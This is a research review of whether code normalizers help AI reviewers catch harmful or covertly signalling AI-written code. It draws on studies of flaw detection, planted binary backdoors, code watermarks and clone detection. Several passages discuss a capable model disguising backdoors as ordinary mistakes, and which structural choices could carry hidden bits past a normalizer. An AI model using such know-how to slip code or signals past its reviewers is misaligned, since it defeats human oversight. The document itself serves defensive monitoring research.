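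The researchers identified 21 common kinds of edit in real project histories and had a model apply them to open-source C and C++ programs. They then checked that each edited program still passed its tests and had its original flaw. An agent received the source code and had to produce an input that would crash the flawed version but not the repaired one. Nobody told the agent where the flaw was or what kind it was.

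The study tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each paired with a coding tool. Their average success rate fell from 32.8% on the original programs to 20.4% on the edited ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, the highest on the originals, fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. Its rate was higher, 49.7%, on six artificial changes of the kind earlier studies used.

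Even with four times the usual budget, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was still 19.8 points lower on the most damaging edits than on the originals. In 80% of the failed runs that the researchers examined, the agent stopped on its own before its budget ran out, after producing an input that triggered no flaw.

However, the study's design probably exaggerates the loss. Zhu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in their original form. This excludes flaws that the model would miss in the original program but find after an edit, and Li and colleagues had seen many such cases. Zhu and colleagues also applied four of the edits in reverse to the original programs. On a set of four tasks, this lowered success from 50% to between 0% and 33%, depending on the edit, which fits the same explanation. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the other five models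 also found fewer flaws after the edits.

The most relevant experiment for a structure-only reviewer let GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the code before analysing it. When the researchers told the model which change they had made, rewriting recovered 25.9 percentage points on the artificial changes but only 3.5 on the natural ones. A normalizer uses the same defence but applies fixed rewrites, so it would probably recover little on the natural changes either.

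Renaming was the most damaging of the artificial changes, lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 63.3% to 23.3%. Removing comments lowered it only to 58.3%. The effect of renaming is much larger than Li and colleagues found, perhaps because their files had at most 500 lines, whereas an agent exploring a whole project uses names to navigate it. Zhu and colleagues also attribute the effect partly to confusing new names, which a normalizer would replace with neutral ones.

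Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, found much smaller losses when agents had to repair bugs. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B on 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, running each model in two agent programs, mini-SWE agent and OpenCode. They made random changes to the code that preserved its behaviour, such as renaming variables, swapping branches and adding code that never runs. For each task, they compared 20 attempts on the original project with one attempt on each of 20 altered versions, because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time on identical code.

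The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, agent program and task collection, but the drop was statistically significant in only six. The largest average drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. Which models lost the most also varied with the setting. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen had the smallest drop of the four models with mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) but the largest with OpenCode (5.5 points).

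Agents often had to do more work even when they succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost of successful runs rose by 4.0% to 22.9% in all eight combinations. Some agents recognised that someone had tampered with the code. One checked the version history, found the alterations in the latest entry and undid them before making its repair.

A repair agent has an easier job in one respect, because it receives a description of the bug. A reviewer looking for hidden behaviour doesn't know what to look for, or whether there is anything to find. Zhu and colleagues set a task closer to the reviewer's, although their agents knew that every program contained a flaw.

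### Planted backdoors in compiled programs

BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the company Quesma, is the closest test of structure-only review for deliberate harm. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026, *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*) added backdoors to open-source network software and compiled it. They gave AI agents the machine code and standard tools for analysing it, but not the source code. In most of the backdoor tasks, an agent had to report that a backdoor existed and identify the function that contained it.

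Compilation removes comments and most names, as a normalizer does, but usually keeps the names of functions in outside libraries. It also rearranges the program, so machine code is harder to read than normalized source, even after a tool converts it back into something like C. The programs also had hundreds or thousands of functions, while a backdoor often took only a dozen lines. A reviewer checking a small change to a program would have much less code to search.

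Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports results for 33 tasks and 26 model entries, some of which are the same model at different reasoning settings. Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, each succeeding in 49% of the backdoor tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also reported backdoors in 17% of the clean programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, succeeded in 46% of the backdoor tasks with no false positives. This is encouraging, but so few tasks can't show that false positives would be rare in a large collection of ordinary software.

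Reasoning effort made a large difference. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 9% of the time at its default setting. GPT-5.4, though newer, scored only 18% at its highest setting and 2% at its default.

Across all models in the original test, 28% of answers about clean programs reported problems that did not exist. In one of them, Gemini 3 Pro described a configuration option that would run any command an attacker supplied, but the source code contained no such option. Grabowski and colleagues expect a practical malware detector to have a false positive rate below 0.001%, since most software is harmless.

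Library calls can help a model find a backdoor. In one successful case, the researchers had altered a web server so that it would run commands hidden in a web request. Claude Opus 4.5 found the backdoor within five minutes by listing the library functions that the server's files used, noticing one that runs commands, and tracing it to the function that called it. However, the calling function had kept its original name, and the model treated the words "debug header" in that name as a sign of a backdoor. A normalizer would have preserved the library call but replaced the calling function's name.

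In another task, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a command, but concluded that this was how the program normally ran scripts. The model had all the evidence it needed to recognize the problem, but it never checked where the command came from. The command arrived in a network message, so anyone able to send such a message could control the machine. A reviewer required to trace the origin of every command before accepting it would have been less likely to make this mistake.

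The best score on the benchmark rose from 21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 49% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The newest models in Quesma's results are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Current models would probably find more of these backdoors, but we can't infer from this how many false alarms they would raise.

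### From accidental flaws to deliberate concealment

Most of the studies that measure detection use flaws that programmers introduced by accident. These flaws may be hard to see, but nobody designed them to get past a reviewer. The rewrites weren't aimed at a particular reviewer either. Mahmud and colleagues, for instance, chose their changes at random. They describe the measured losses as lower bounds, because someone who could adjust the changes in response to an agent's answers might cause larger losses.

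Grabowski and colleagues made little effort to disguise the backdoors in BinaryAudit, and they say a skilled human analyst could find them fairly easily. A capable model trying to look innocent could write a backdoor that looks more like an ordinary mistake. Success on BinaryAudit is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer would catch such a model, and failure is stronger evidence that it would not.

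Accidental flaws may also be harder to find than some deliberate backdoors. A missing check leaves no extra code to notice, whereas what Thomas and Francillon call an explicit backdoor needs a trigger, a payload and often a call that affects the outside world, all of which a reviewer can trace. Detection rates for accidental flaws could therefore be too low as estimates for deliberate harm if the author adds a separate mechanism, or too high if the author deliberately makes a small error that causes the damage.

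In a direct test, a capable model would write harmful programs that look innocent, along with harmless programs for the same tasks. Current models would then review the normalized versions, and researchers would count the harmful programs the models missed and the harmless ones they flagged. None of the studies described here combines all of these conditions.

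## What code watermarks show about signals that survive rewriting

An AI agent could also hide a signal in a program's structure, and the signal need not affect what the program does. The best evidence on whether such signals survive rewriting comes from code watermarks, which show where code came from. A company might use one to recognise code that its model wrote. Watermarks usually consist of choices among equivalent ways of writing a program, and researchers have measured how well they survive changes much like those a normalizer makes.

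### How many bits can survive

Suppose a program has ten places where its author can independently choose between two equivalent forms. The author can then write 2^10 = 1,024 versions of the program, so the choice of version can carry ten bits of information. If a normalizer always puts seven of the ten places into one fixed form, only 2^3 = 8 different texts can come out. Each could have come from 128 originals, and someone who sees only the normalized text can't tell which. The signal therefore carries at most three bits, whatever encoding the author and the recipient agreed on.

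If the author's versions of a program normalize to M different texts, at most log2 M bits survive. A perfect canonical form would make M equal to 1 and leave no signal. Indistinguishability obfuscation would have nearly the same effect on circuits of equal size, but it is far too slow to use. Ordinary normalizers preserve some of the author's choices, and even three bits are enough to encode a yes or no.

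*Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents SrcMarker, a code watermark that can vary ten features of a function's style and structure. Two features have four options each and the other eight have two, which gives 4,096 combinations, or 12 bits. Few functions allow all of them. For example, a function without loops has no loop type to vary. In a large collection of Java functions, the average function allowed about 18 combinations, or just over four bits.

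Longer programs offer more choices between equivalent forms. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) uses eight pairs of equivalent forms in Python, along with the style of variable names. The shortest files, averaging 42 lines, had about 11 places where one of the eight pairs applied, and the longest, averaging 463 lines, had about 75. The normalizer passes described in the first section convert two of the pairs to a single form each (`x = x + 1` and `x += 1`, `a < b` and `b > a`), but the other six would come through unchanged. A developer could add passes for those six, but some need care. For example, swapping `a + b` for `b + a` is safe with whole numbers but not with text, because it changes the order of the joined text.

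The limit applies only to recipients who see the normalized code. If a reviewer approves the normalized version and then publishes the original, anyone who reads the original can still recover all ten bits.

### How an N-gram watermark works

A language model writes code one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. According to *Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the most common kind of watermark for model-written code uses N-grams, which are runs of N consecutive tokens.

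With N set to 5, the watermarking software combines the four preceding tokens with a secret key before the model generates each new token. From these it computes a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software uses this number to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and slightly raises the scores of the green tokens so that the model generates them more often.

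A detector that has the key can rebuild the lists from the finished text and count the green tokens. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, m is the number of tokens scored and K is the number that turn out to be green, the detector computes:

z = (K − mγ) / √(mγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the detector scores 100 tokens. Unmarked code should contain about 25 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. If the detector finds 45, z is about 4.6, which is strong evidence of a watermark.

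This basic design can show whether the mark is present, but it can't carry a longer message. The push towards green tokens can also lead the model to write a faulty program or one that behaves differently, so the watermark doesn't only select among equivalent programs. In one setting that made the watermark easy to detect, the model solved 84% as many test problems as it did without the watermark.

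The design makes the mark sensitive to small edits. Changing one token can affect five scores, its own and those of the next four tokens, whose lists depend on it. The name `total` appears three times in the averaging function from the first section, so renaming it could change up to 15 scores.

Researchers often measure detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives every program a score and flags those above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more marked programs but also raises the false positive rate, the share of unmarked programs that the detector flags. The curve plots the share of marked programs caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random marked program scores higher than a random unmarked one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of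 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still miss many watermarked programs. Choi and colleagues tested STONE, a token-based watermark, on short Python solutions and measured an AUROC of 0.869. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught only 42.8% of the watermarked programs.

### Early tests of token watermarks

*Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (Suresh, Ugare and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of how well such marks survive in code. It used two small models, Llama-7B and CodeLlama-7B, to write Python functions with two watermarking schemes. The first, UMD, chooses its green list from the preceding tokens. The second, Unigram, uses the same green list throughout, which its designers expected to make it more resistant to edits. Single functions were too short for reliable detection, so the study ran the detector on three at a time.

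The researchers then made five random changes to each program. For Llama-7B, the detector caught the following shares of marked code:

| Change | UMD | Unigram |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Renaming | 57% | 20% |
| Adding dead code | 38% | 1% |
| Adding print statements | 58% | 32% |
| Wrapping statements in error handlers | 22% | 11% |
| A mixture | 34% | 14% |

The results for CodeLlama-7B were similar. Across both models, detection fell below 50% in 16 of the 20 combinations of watermark and change.

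Of these changes, only renaming resembles what a normalizer does. The others add code, and an extra print statement does not strictly preserve behaviour because it changes the program's output. The study also made only five changes per program. A normalizer renames every local variable at once, so it should damage the watermark more.

### A random walk over equivalent programs

The Illinois results left open whether a better N-gram watermark could survive rewriting. Zhang and colleagues argue that, under one assumption, none can. They treat obfuscation as a random walk that starts from a marked program. Each step applies a behaviour-preserving change chosen at random from a fixed set of rules, such as renaming a variable or adding or deleting a comment or dead code. The rules must include doing nothing, and every change must be reversible. A limit on program length keeps the number of reachable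 programs finite.

Under these conditions, standard probability theory shows that, after enough steps, the walk's chance of arriving at any particular program is the same for every starting program in the group that the rules connect. Similarly, after enough shuffling, no one can work out the original order of a pack of cards from its final order.

This part of the argument is proved, but only within a group of correct programs that the rules can turn into one another. No sequence of changes leads from one group to another. If the rules can only rename variables, for example, they never turn a `while` loop into a `for` loop, so a watermark in the choice of loop would survive any number of changes.

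The proof therefore relies on an assumption called distribution consistency, which is that the detector flags the same share of programs in each group as among all correct programs. Under this assumption, a detector with a false positive rate of ε misses a share 1 − ε of the marked programs after a long walk, or 99% if the rate is 1%. If the walk stops early, while its distribution is still within a distance δ of the final one, the detector misses at least 1 − ε − δ.

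The assumption is plausible for N-gram watermarks, because ordinary changes to names, comments and expressions alter the runs of tokens that the detector relies on. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,620 strongly watermarked Python programs (average z-score 5.9), running 30 random walks of 100 steps from each. For 1,557 programs (96.11%), a statistical test at the 5% level found no significant difference between the 30 final z-scores and the bell curve expected of unmarked code.

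Even if the assumption were exactly true, this test would reject it about 5% of the time, so the 63 rejections are no cause for concern. But the test can't detect a small bias with only 30 scores. In a related experiment, the average AUROC after such walks was 0.512, so a faint signal may remain, but not a useful one.

Ordinary tools had the same effect as the random walk. The researchers ran four publicly available obfuscators on Python and JavaScript code from two models, using three watermarks, including Google's SynthID. Before obfuscation, some settings had an AUROC above 0.9 with little loss of code quality. Afterwards, all but 9 of 1,280 results were between 0.4 and 0.6. Even PyMinifier, which only makes code more compact, brought 97.5% of its results into that range.

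The researchers also built an unrealistically strong watermark to test whether one that was easier to detect would also survive rewriting better. For each task, a model wrote 500 solutions, and the software kept the one with the most marked 5-grams among those that passed the tests. The watermark's AUROC was 0.97, but it fell to 0.51 after UglifyJS, a tool that compacts JavaScript, processed the code.

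Longer programs did not help either. On 50 bug-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the settings that kept the agent effective had an average AUROC of only 0.61 before obfuscation and 0.49 after it.

### Marks in program structure

Some watermarks use features that renaming and reformatting don't change. Older software watermarks were mostly for compiled programs, and some reordered a program's functions or added an unused one. Path-based watermarks use the branches a program takes on a particular input, so the detector has to run the program to read them. A normalizer that keeps control flow would probably leave a path-based mark intact.

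SrcMarker puts four bits into each function by choosing both variable names and structural forms. Yang and colleagues also tested versions that used only names or only structure. The table shows bit accuracy on Java functions, which is the share of bits the detector read correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Version | No changes | Half the variables renamed | Two structural changes |
|---|---|---|---|
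| Names and structure | 97.3% | 79.9% | 77.0% |
| Names only | 91.3% | 68.7% | 91.0% |
| Structure only | 74.2% | 72.8% | 45.8% |

The structural version was weak from the start because most functions offer few choices. Renaming half the variables hardly affected it, but two random structural changes erased it. Renaming all the variables in code marked with the full version reduced bit accuracy to 62.7%.

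Weak marks in individual functions can add up over a project. At four bits per function, 25 functions carry 100 bits. Guessing would match about 50 of them, with a standard deviation of 5. A detector as accurate as the structural version is after renaming would match about 73, which is very unlikely by chance. Yang and colleagues used a test of this kind on whole projects and wrongly found a watermark in 0.94% of unmarked ones. Confirming a mark the detector already knows is easier than reading an unknown message, but the calculation suggests a reviewer shouldn't judge a signal by one function.

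More recent designs carry more bits or survive more changes. The mark by Choi and colleagues carries 24 bits per file, and changes to spacing or comments never affect it because the detector reads the syntax tree. In files averaging 94 lines, the detector recovered all 24 bits 97.6% of the time after eight variables were renamed, but only 16.2% of the time after sixteen were. In the longest files, it succeeded every time after 32 renamings. The study didn't test renaming every variable. A normalizer would do this, and it would remove the part of the mark that depends on naming style.

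The researchers also altered every instance of one structural pair at a time. In the 94-line files, the mark then survived in 29.9% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the pair. Changing the order of operands, as in `a + b`, did the most damage because that order is the most common of the eight choices. In the longest files, the mark survived in at least 81.6% of cases for every pair.

The transformations in other studies differ, but the results also suggest that marks tend to survive the changes they do not depend on:

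- *MATRIX* (2026) tested its watermark against Black, a standard tool that puts Python code into one layout. Detection remained between 97% and 100%.
- *SynMark* (2026) places its mark while the model writes the code. After all the names had changed, the detector still read 82.3% of the bits correctly in code from CodeLlama and 83.8% in code from DeepSeek-Coder. With a third model, OpenCoder, accuracy was 77.6% after renaming and 64.2% after random structural changes.
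- *CLASP* (2025) tested renaming of up to all variables and up to three random structural changes. Its mark was much more stable than SrcMarker's as the share of renamed variables increased, though accuracy fell for every method.

Some structural marks do not survive rewriting. The ACW watermark applies a set of standard code improvements, and its detector checks whether applying them again changes anything. In tests by Choi and colleagues, any single kind of change to the code reduced detection to zero. Reformatting also damaged the watermark in the *MATRIX* tests, because some of ACW's rules concern layout.

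### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can change names, loops and expressions at the same time. Choi and colleagues asked five models to refactor watermarked files without changing the code's behaviour. The 24-bit watermark survived in at most 1.6% of files rewritten by the four stronger models, including GPT-4.1. It survived in 32.8% of files rewritten by GPT-3.5-turbo, because that model often left some of the original names or structure in place.

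The paper also proves that if a rewriter's output depends only on what a program does, that output can't contain any information about a mark that left the program's behaviour unchanged. A detector could then match a 24-bit message only by luck, with a chance of about one in 17 million. But real models take the original text as input and may copy some of its author's choices. The theorem applies to them only to the extent that their output doesn't depend on those choices.

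A later watermark takes advantage of this. In *RoCoMark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from that of *Disappearing Ink*, trained a four-bit mark on code that language models had rewritten. They then had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrite marked Python functions. On average, the detector read 75.3% of the bits correctly, and its AUROC was 0.742. When MiMo-V2.5-Pro, one of the five, did the rewriting, the detector recovered all four bits in 46% of the functions, compared with 36% for SrcMarker. The detector wrongly found the expected mark in 4.6% of unmarked functions.

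The two studies conflict less than they seem. Recovering all 24 bits is much harder than reading most of four, so a partial trace could count as a failure in the earlier study and a success in the later one. The strength of the rewriting also matters. An early version of the *RoCoMark* watermark, tested before most of its training, had a bit accuracy of 79% under the mildest rewriting instructions and 64% under the strongest, which called for changes to names, loops, control flow and intermediate steps.

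### Signals outside the normalizer's reach

Some choices about how to organize a program lie outside the text that a normalizer rewrites. *Blind Watermarking of Software Repositories via Module Placement* (2026) describes a 64-bit mark encoded in where a project keeps its modules, the files that make up the program. The study tested the mark on three large Python projects, Django, Salt and Pylint, using the text transformations that researchers use against other watermarks. All 64 bits survived every transformation, but moving files does damage the mark. The tests left file names and the names of top-level definitions unchanged. Barkhordar and Thapa's normalizer also leaves the names of top-level functions unchanged.

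*Disappearing Ink* notes that obfuscators generally keep calls to outside libraries, and it proposes a watermark based on the choice between equivalent calls. The paper only sketches this design and gives no test results. Normalizers usually keep library function names too, so the choice would remain visible in the normalized code. A normalizer could reduce such signals by replacing documented synonyms, such as pandas' `isnull` and `isna`, with a single name. Calls that are only sometimes equivalent would be harder to merge safely.

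### From watermarks to normalizers

The failure of token watermarks is good evidence that normalization destroys signals in wording. The counting argument gives a stronger reason to believe this about signals in comments, spacing or the names of local variables. If every variant has the same normalized text, no detector can tell them apart after normalization.

The same evidence doesn't show that normalization destroys structural signals. The theorem in *Disappearing Ink* assumes that the rewriting rules can scramble whatever the detector measures. *Disappearing Ink* notes that a mark in the syntax tree would survive if the rules could only change variable names. A normalizer that deletes comments, renames variables and reprints the code is close to that case.

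A developer also can't assume that a signal will survive a normalizer at the same rate that a watermark survives in published tests. Most studies make random changes, which miss some places, so a mark repeated often enough can still be recovered. A normalizer changes every instance of the forms it covers and none of the others. In one example from *RoCoMark*, all four watermark bits survived when DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote a function but kept its `while` loop. Wang and colleagues' normalizer turns `for` loops into `while` loops, so it would have erased any information carried by the choice between them.

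Watermark designers also don't usually optimise against a particular normalizer. They expect edits they can't predict, and they want the watermarked code to look natural and false alarms to be rare. An AI agent that knew exactly which forms a normalizer left unchanged would have an easier task than they do, so published survival rates could understate the risk. The counting bound still limits such an agent, because it holds for every possible signal. A normalizer's developers can look for equivalent forms that still differ after normalization and add passes for the most common ones.

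The watermark studies give no reason to think that normalization removes harmful behaviour, however many watermark bits it removes, because their rewrites are meant to preserve what the program does. *RoCoMark* counted a rewritten function only if it passed the original's tests, and three of the four obfuscators in *Disappearing Ink* left every test result unchanged. A language model might accidentally drop a harmful action that no test covers, but none of these studies measured how often that happens.

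## What clone detection shows about recognising the same behaviour in a new form

If a rewritten program keeps its harmful behaviour, a reviewer may have to recognise familiar behaviour in unfamiliar code. Research on clone detection tests a version of this skill. Code clones are identical or similar pieces of code. Programmers create many of them by copying and pasting, and maintainers look for them so they can fix a bug in every copy.

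### The four types of clone

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, set out the usual classification, which has four types. Take a small function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to `n`:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        total += i
    return total
```

A Type-1 clone differs from the original only in comments, spacing and layout. For example, adding the comment `# running total` after the second line produces a Type-1 clone. A Type-2 clone can also have different names, data types or literal values. Replacing `sum_to`, `n`, `total` and `i` with `add_up`, `limit`, `result` and `k` produces a Type-2 clone.

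In a Type-3 clone, someone has also added, removed or changed statements, but the structure is still similar:

```python
def add_up(limit):
    if limit < 1:
        return 0
    result = 0
    for k in range(1, limit + 1):
        result = result + k
    return result
```

The new test at the top makes no difference, because the loop does not run when `limit` is below 1 and the function would return 0 anyway.

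A Type-4 clone, or semantic clone, does the same job with a different structure:

```python
def add_up(limit):
    return limit * (limit + 1) // 2
```

Given 4, every version returns 10. Normalization affects the types differently:

| Type | What can differ | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comments, spacing, layout | Identical |
| 2 | Also names, data types, literal values | Identical if only the names differ |
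| 3 | Also some statements | More alike, sometimes identical |
| 4 | The whole structure | Still different in general |

A normalizer that also replaces function names turns the original and its Type-1 and Type-2 copies into the same text:

```python
def f0(v0):
    v1 = 0
    for v2 in range(1, v0 + 1):
        v1 += v2
    return v1
```

Literal values are the exception because changing them can change what a function does. A copy that starts at 2 instead of 1 still counts as a Type-2 clone, but it returns 9 when given 4. A correct normalizer preserves this difference. Replacing every number with the same token would make the two functions identical and hide the difference from the reviewer.

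In the Type-3 clone, normalization shortens `result = result + k` to match the original but keeps the early test unless the tool can prove it redundant. In the Type-4 clone, normalization changes only the names. A developer could add a rule for this formula, but because equivalence is undecidable, no set of rules can cover every semantic clone.

The loop and the formula are equivalent only if they are never called with a number below −1. Given −2, the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 1.

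### Why high scores need care

Many modern detectors use a neural network to turn each piece of code into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. They then measure how closely two embeddings z1 and z2 point in the same direction:

sim(z1, z2) = (z1 · z2) / (‖z1‖ ‖z2‖)

The detector reports a clone if the cosine similarity between two embeddings is above a chosen threshold. For example, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Training adjusts the network until clones get similar embeddings and other pairs don't. The network can learn any feature that separates the two groups in its training data, even one unrelated to behaviour.

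For years the standard test was BigCloneBench, a collection of Java functions from open-source projects. According to *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (2025), BigCloneBench's makers chose a set of common tasks, searched a large body of code for functions that might perform each one, and labelled any two functions as clones if they performed the same task. Under this rule, two functions could count as clones because both copy a file, even if one also does something quite different.

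Reported F1 scores on this benchmark are as high as 0.96, but most of its labels for semantic clones appear to be wrong. Two researchers sampled 406 of the pairs with these labels and estimated that 93.9% of all such pairs are mislabelled (95% confidence interval 91.5% to 96.2%). The errors may affect the results of more than two-thirds of the 179 papers they reviewed. They still consider the benchmark suitable for its original purpose of testing detectors of Type 1 to 3 clones.

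A detector could score well without understanding the code. Yu, Hu and colleagues found earlier, in *Assessing and Improving an Evaluation Dataset for Detecting Semantic Code Clones*, that a simple linear model did well on BigCloneBench by matching the names in each pair of functions. Programmers who write code for the same task tend to choose the same words. Normalization removes most of those words, so a score that depends on them doesn't show how well a detector would do with structure alone.

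The wrong labels may also make capable models look worse than they are, because a model that correctly rejects a mislabelled pair is scored as wrong. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on BigCloneBench and on CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.943 on CodeNet data, but all five models did much worse on BigCloneBench. The researchers had matched the two main Java datasets for how alike the paired programs looked, so a difference in how alike they looked cannot explain the gap.

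Results from Xu and colleagues fit this explanation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash accepted only 17.6% of the pairs labelled as clones in BigCloneBench, although 95.7% of the pairs it accepted had that label. On Google Code Jam solutions, the same model had an F1 score of 98.5%.

The F1 score itself can mislead. It combines precision P with recall R, the share of real clones that the detector finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

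Neither part of the score directly measures how many non-clones the detector rejects. In one test by Xu and colleagues, the detector ASTNN scored 88.6% on altered BigCloneBench pairs but wrongly classified 98.6% of the non-clones as clones. It could still score well because about four-fifths of the pairs in that test were labelled as clones. A detector that classifies nearly everything as a clone would be useless for code review, even with a high score.

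### Tests on better data

CodeNet's labels are more reliable, because two accepted solutions to one problem should do the same job. But its non-clones are easy to recognise. Zhu and colleagues made them by pairing solutions to different problems, and only 3 of the 700 non-clone pairs in their main dataset were at least 60% alike after names were standardised. A model could score well just by telling different tasks apart, whereas a reviewer may need to notice that two almost identical programs differ in a single operator.

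The study also asked each model the same question five times. Every model except Llama 3.1 gave the same verdict all five times on more than 90% of the pairs, and the F1 scores varied by less than 0.03. Asking again is still a weak check, because a model can repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct answer.

*Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues, 2026) trained a specialised detector only on pairs of semantic clones. Without non-clones, a network could meet the training goal by giving all code the same embedding. The method prevents this by also requiring each number in an embedding to vary between programs and to carry different information from the other numbers.

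The detector achieved F1 scores of 0.977 for C#, 0.968 for Java and 0.920 for Python on GPTCloneBench, which was built by asking a GPT model for new versions of existing code, then filtering and testing the results. Training on Python carried over well to Java and C# but less well to C. The detector beat the general models GPT-OSS and Qwen, which had no special training for the task, and roughly matched DeepSeek-R1 at a much lower running cost.

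These scores are more trustworthy than the old ones because the code in GPTCloneBench was checked to make sure it worked. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) points out that the benchmark's reliance on model-written code limits its variety. That may matter less for a reviewer of AI-written code, but the GPT model was not trying to make its versions hard to recognise.

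Detectors also struggle with code that does something missing from their training data. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* tested six leading models on such clones and found a significant drop in performance. Extra training that contrasts clones with non-clones helped the specialised models, and a prompt based on the same idea helped the general ones. This matters for security because new harmful code may do something that no training example did.

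Xu and colleagues tested how well 14 detectors handle rewritten code. They left one program in each pair unchanged and applied 51 kinds of small, behaviour-preserving edits to the other wherever the code allowed. The edits covered names, constants, expressions, statements, conditions and loops. To check the edits, they ran 383 programs from Code Jam and 782 from OJClone, another contest collection, before and after the changes, and found no difference in behaviour.

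The specialised detectors did badly when the code was changed. Of the 25 combinations of detector and dataset with an F1 score above 90% on the original code, 21 had a drop of at least 10 percentage points. CodeBERT, a widely used model, fell from 94.1% to 19.9% on the Code Jam programs. A high score on the original code did not prevent a large drop. On OJClone, CodeBERT and another detector, xASTNN, both started above 99%, but CodeBERT fell to 52.9% and xASTNN to 90.4%.

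Language models given a written instruction had smaller drops in score on the Code Jam programs than any specialised detector. Jev, the most stable, fell from 99.8% to 91.4%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 98.5% to 57.6%. DeepSeek labelled no non-clones as clones, but it missed about 60% of the rewritten clones.

A normalizer can undo several of the 51 edits, such as renaming and turning `a < b` into `b > a`. Normalizing both programs before comparing them would probably recover some of the loss, though the study did not include this step. The edits were also local, and none replaced one algorithm with another the way the formula in the Type-4 example does.

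Running code can help detect clones that a model misses because they are written differently. In *HyClone* (2025), Liang, Ying and colleagues used a model to judge whether two Python functions were equivalent. If the model classified them as different, the software ran both functions on inputs the model had generated and compared the outputs. Recall rose from 6% to 81% with GPT-4o-mini, from 58% to 85% with DeepSeek-V3, and from 68% to 85% with Qwen3-235B. Precision fell slightly in each case, to about 50%, so about half of the reported clones were wrong.

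Part of the reason may be the matching rule, under which two functions matched if their outputs agreed on at least 80% of the inputs. That threshold is reasonable for finding duplicated code but far too loose for a security review, where a single disagreement may be the harmful case. Even if the rule had required full agreement, the loop and the formula would still have matched if every test input were positive.

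### Equivalence checking

Equivalence checking is stricter than clone detection because it requires two programs to give the same output for every possible input. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. (Li and Wei's team is different from the one that tested models on obfuscated vulnerabilities.) The most accurate model, o3-mini, scored 78.0% overall, compared with 50% for guessing.

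| Type of pair | Best accuracy of any model |
|---|---|
| Python contest solutions with renamed variables | 91.5% |
| Short machine-code programs, one rewritten for speed | 84.5% |
| Python solutions with different algorithms | 84.2% |
| Python solutions with different algorithms and renamed variables | 83.2% |
| C programs, one with some code removed | 68.8% |
| Graphics-processor programs with rearranged loops and memory use | 62.3% |

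In each C pair, one program had some of the other's code removed, and the two were equivalent only if that code was dead. The programs averaged 541 lines, and the model had to work out whether the missing lines could affect what the program did. Deleting dead code during normalization requires a similar judgement.

When programs looked very different, the models tended to assume they behaved differently. On the graphics-processor programs, o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. The non-equivalent pairs were fairly easy, since they came from unrelated programs. The researchers then took one equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and made two faulty versions, each missing a different one of the instructions that make parallel threads wait for one another. o3-mini called both versions equivalent to the original. When the researchers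 gave it a hint about the missing instructions, it explained both faults correctly.

These results are from early 2025, and newer models do far better on some tests of equivalence. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) started with 418 short Python functions and applied one to five changes to each. Five of the nine kinds of change preserved behaviour, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. The other four altered it, for example by swapping `+` and `-`, and each function received at most one of these. *SCRBench* also normalized the layout and removed comments, so the original and changed versions differed only in these changes.

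Five models then attempted three tasks on a balanced sample of 4,500 pairs. The first was to say whether the two versions were equivalent. The second, used only for non-equivalent pairs, was to name the kind of change that altered the behaviour. The third was to list all the changes in an order that would turn one version into the other.

| Model | Equivalent or not | Naming the altering change | Listing all the changes |
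|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.69% | 93.47% | 26.82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.16% | 97.07% | 39.27% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.71% | 54.44% | 25.11% |
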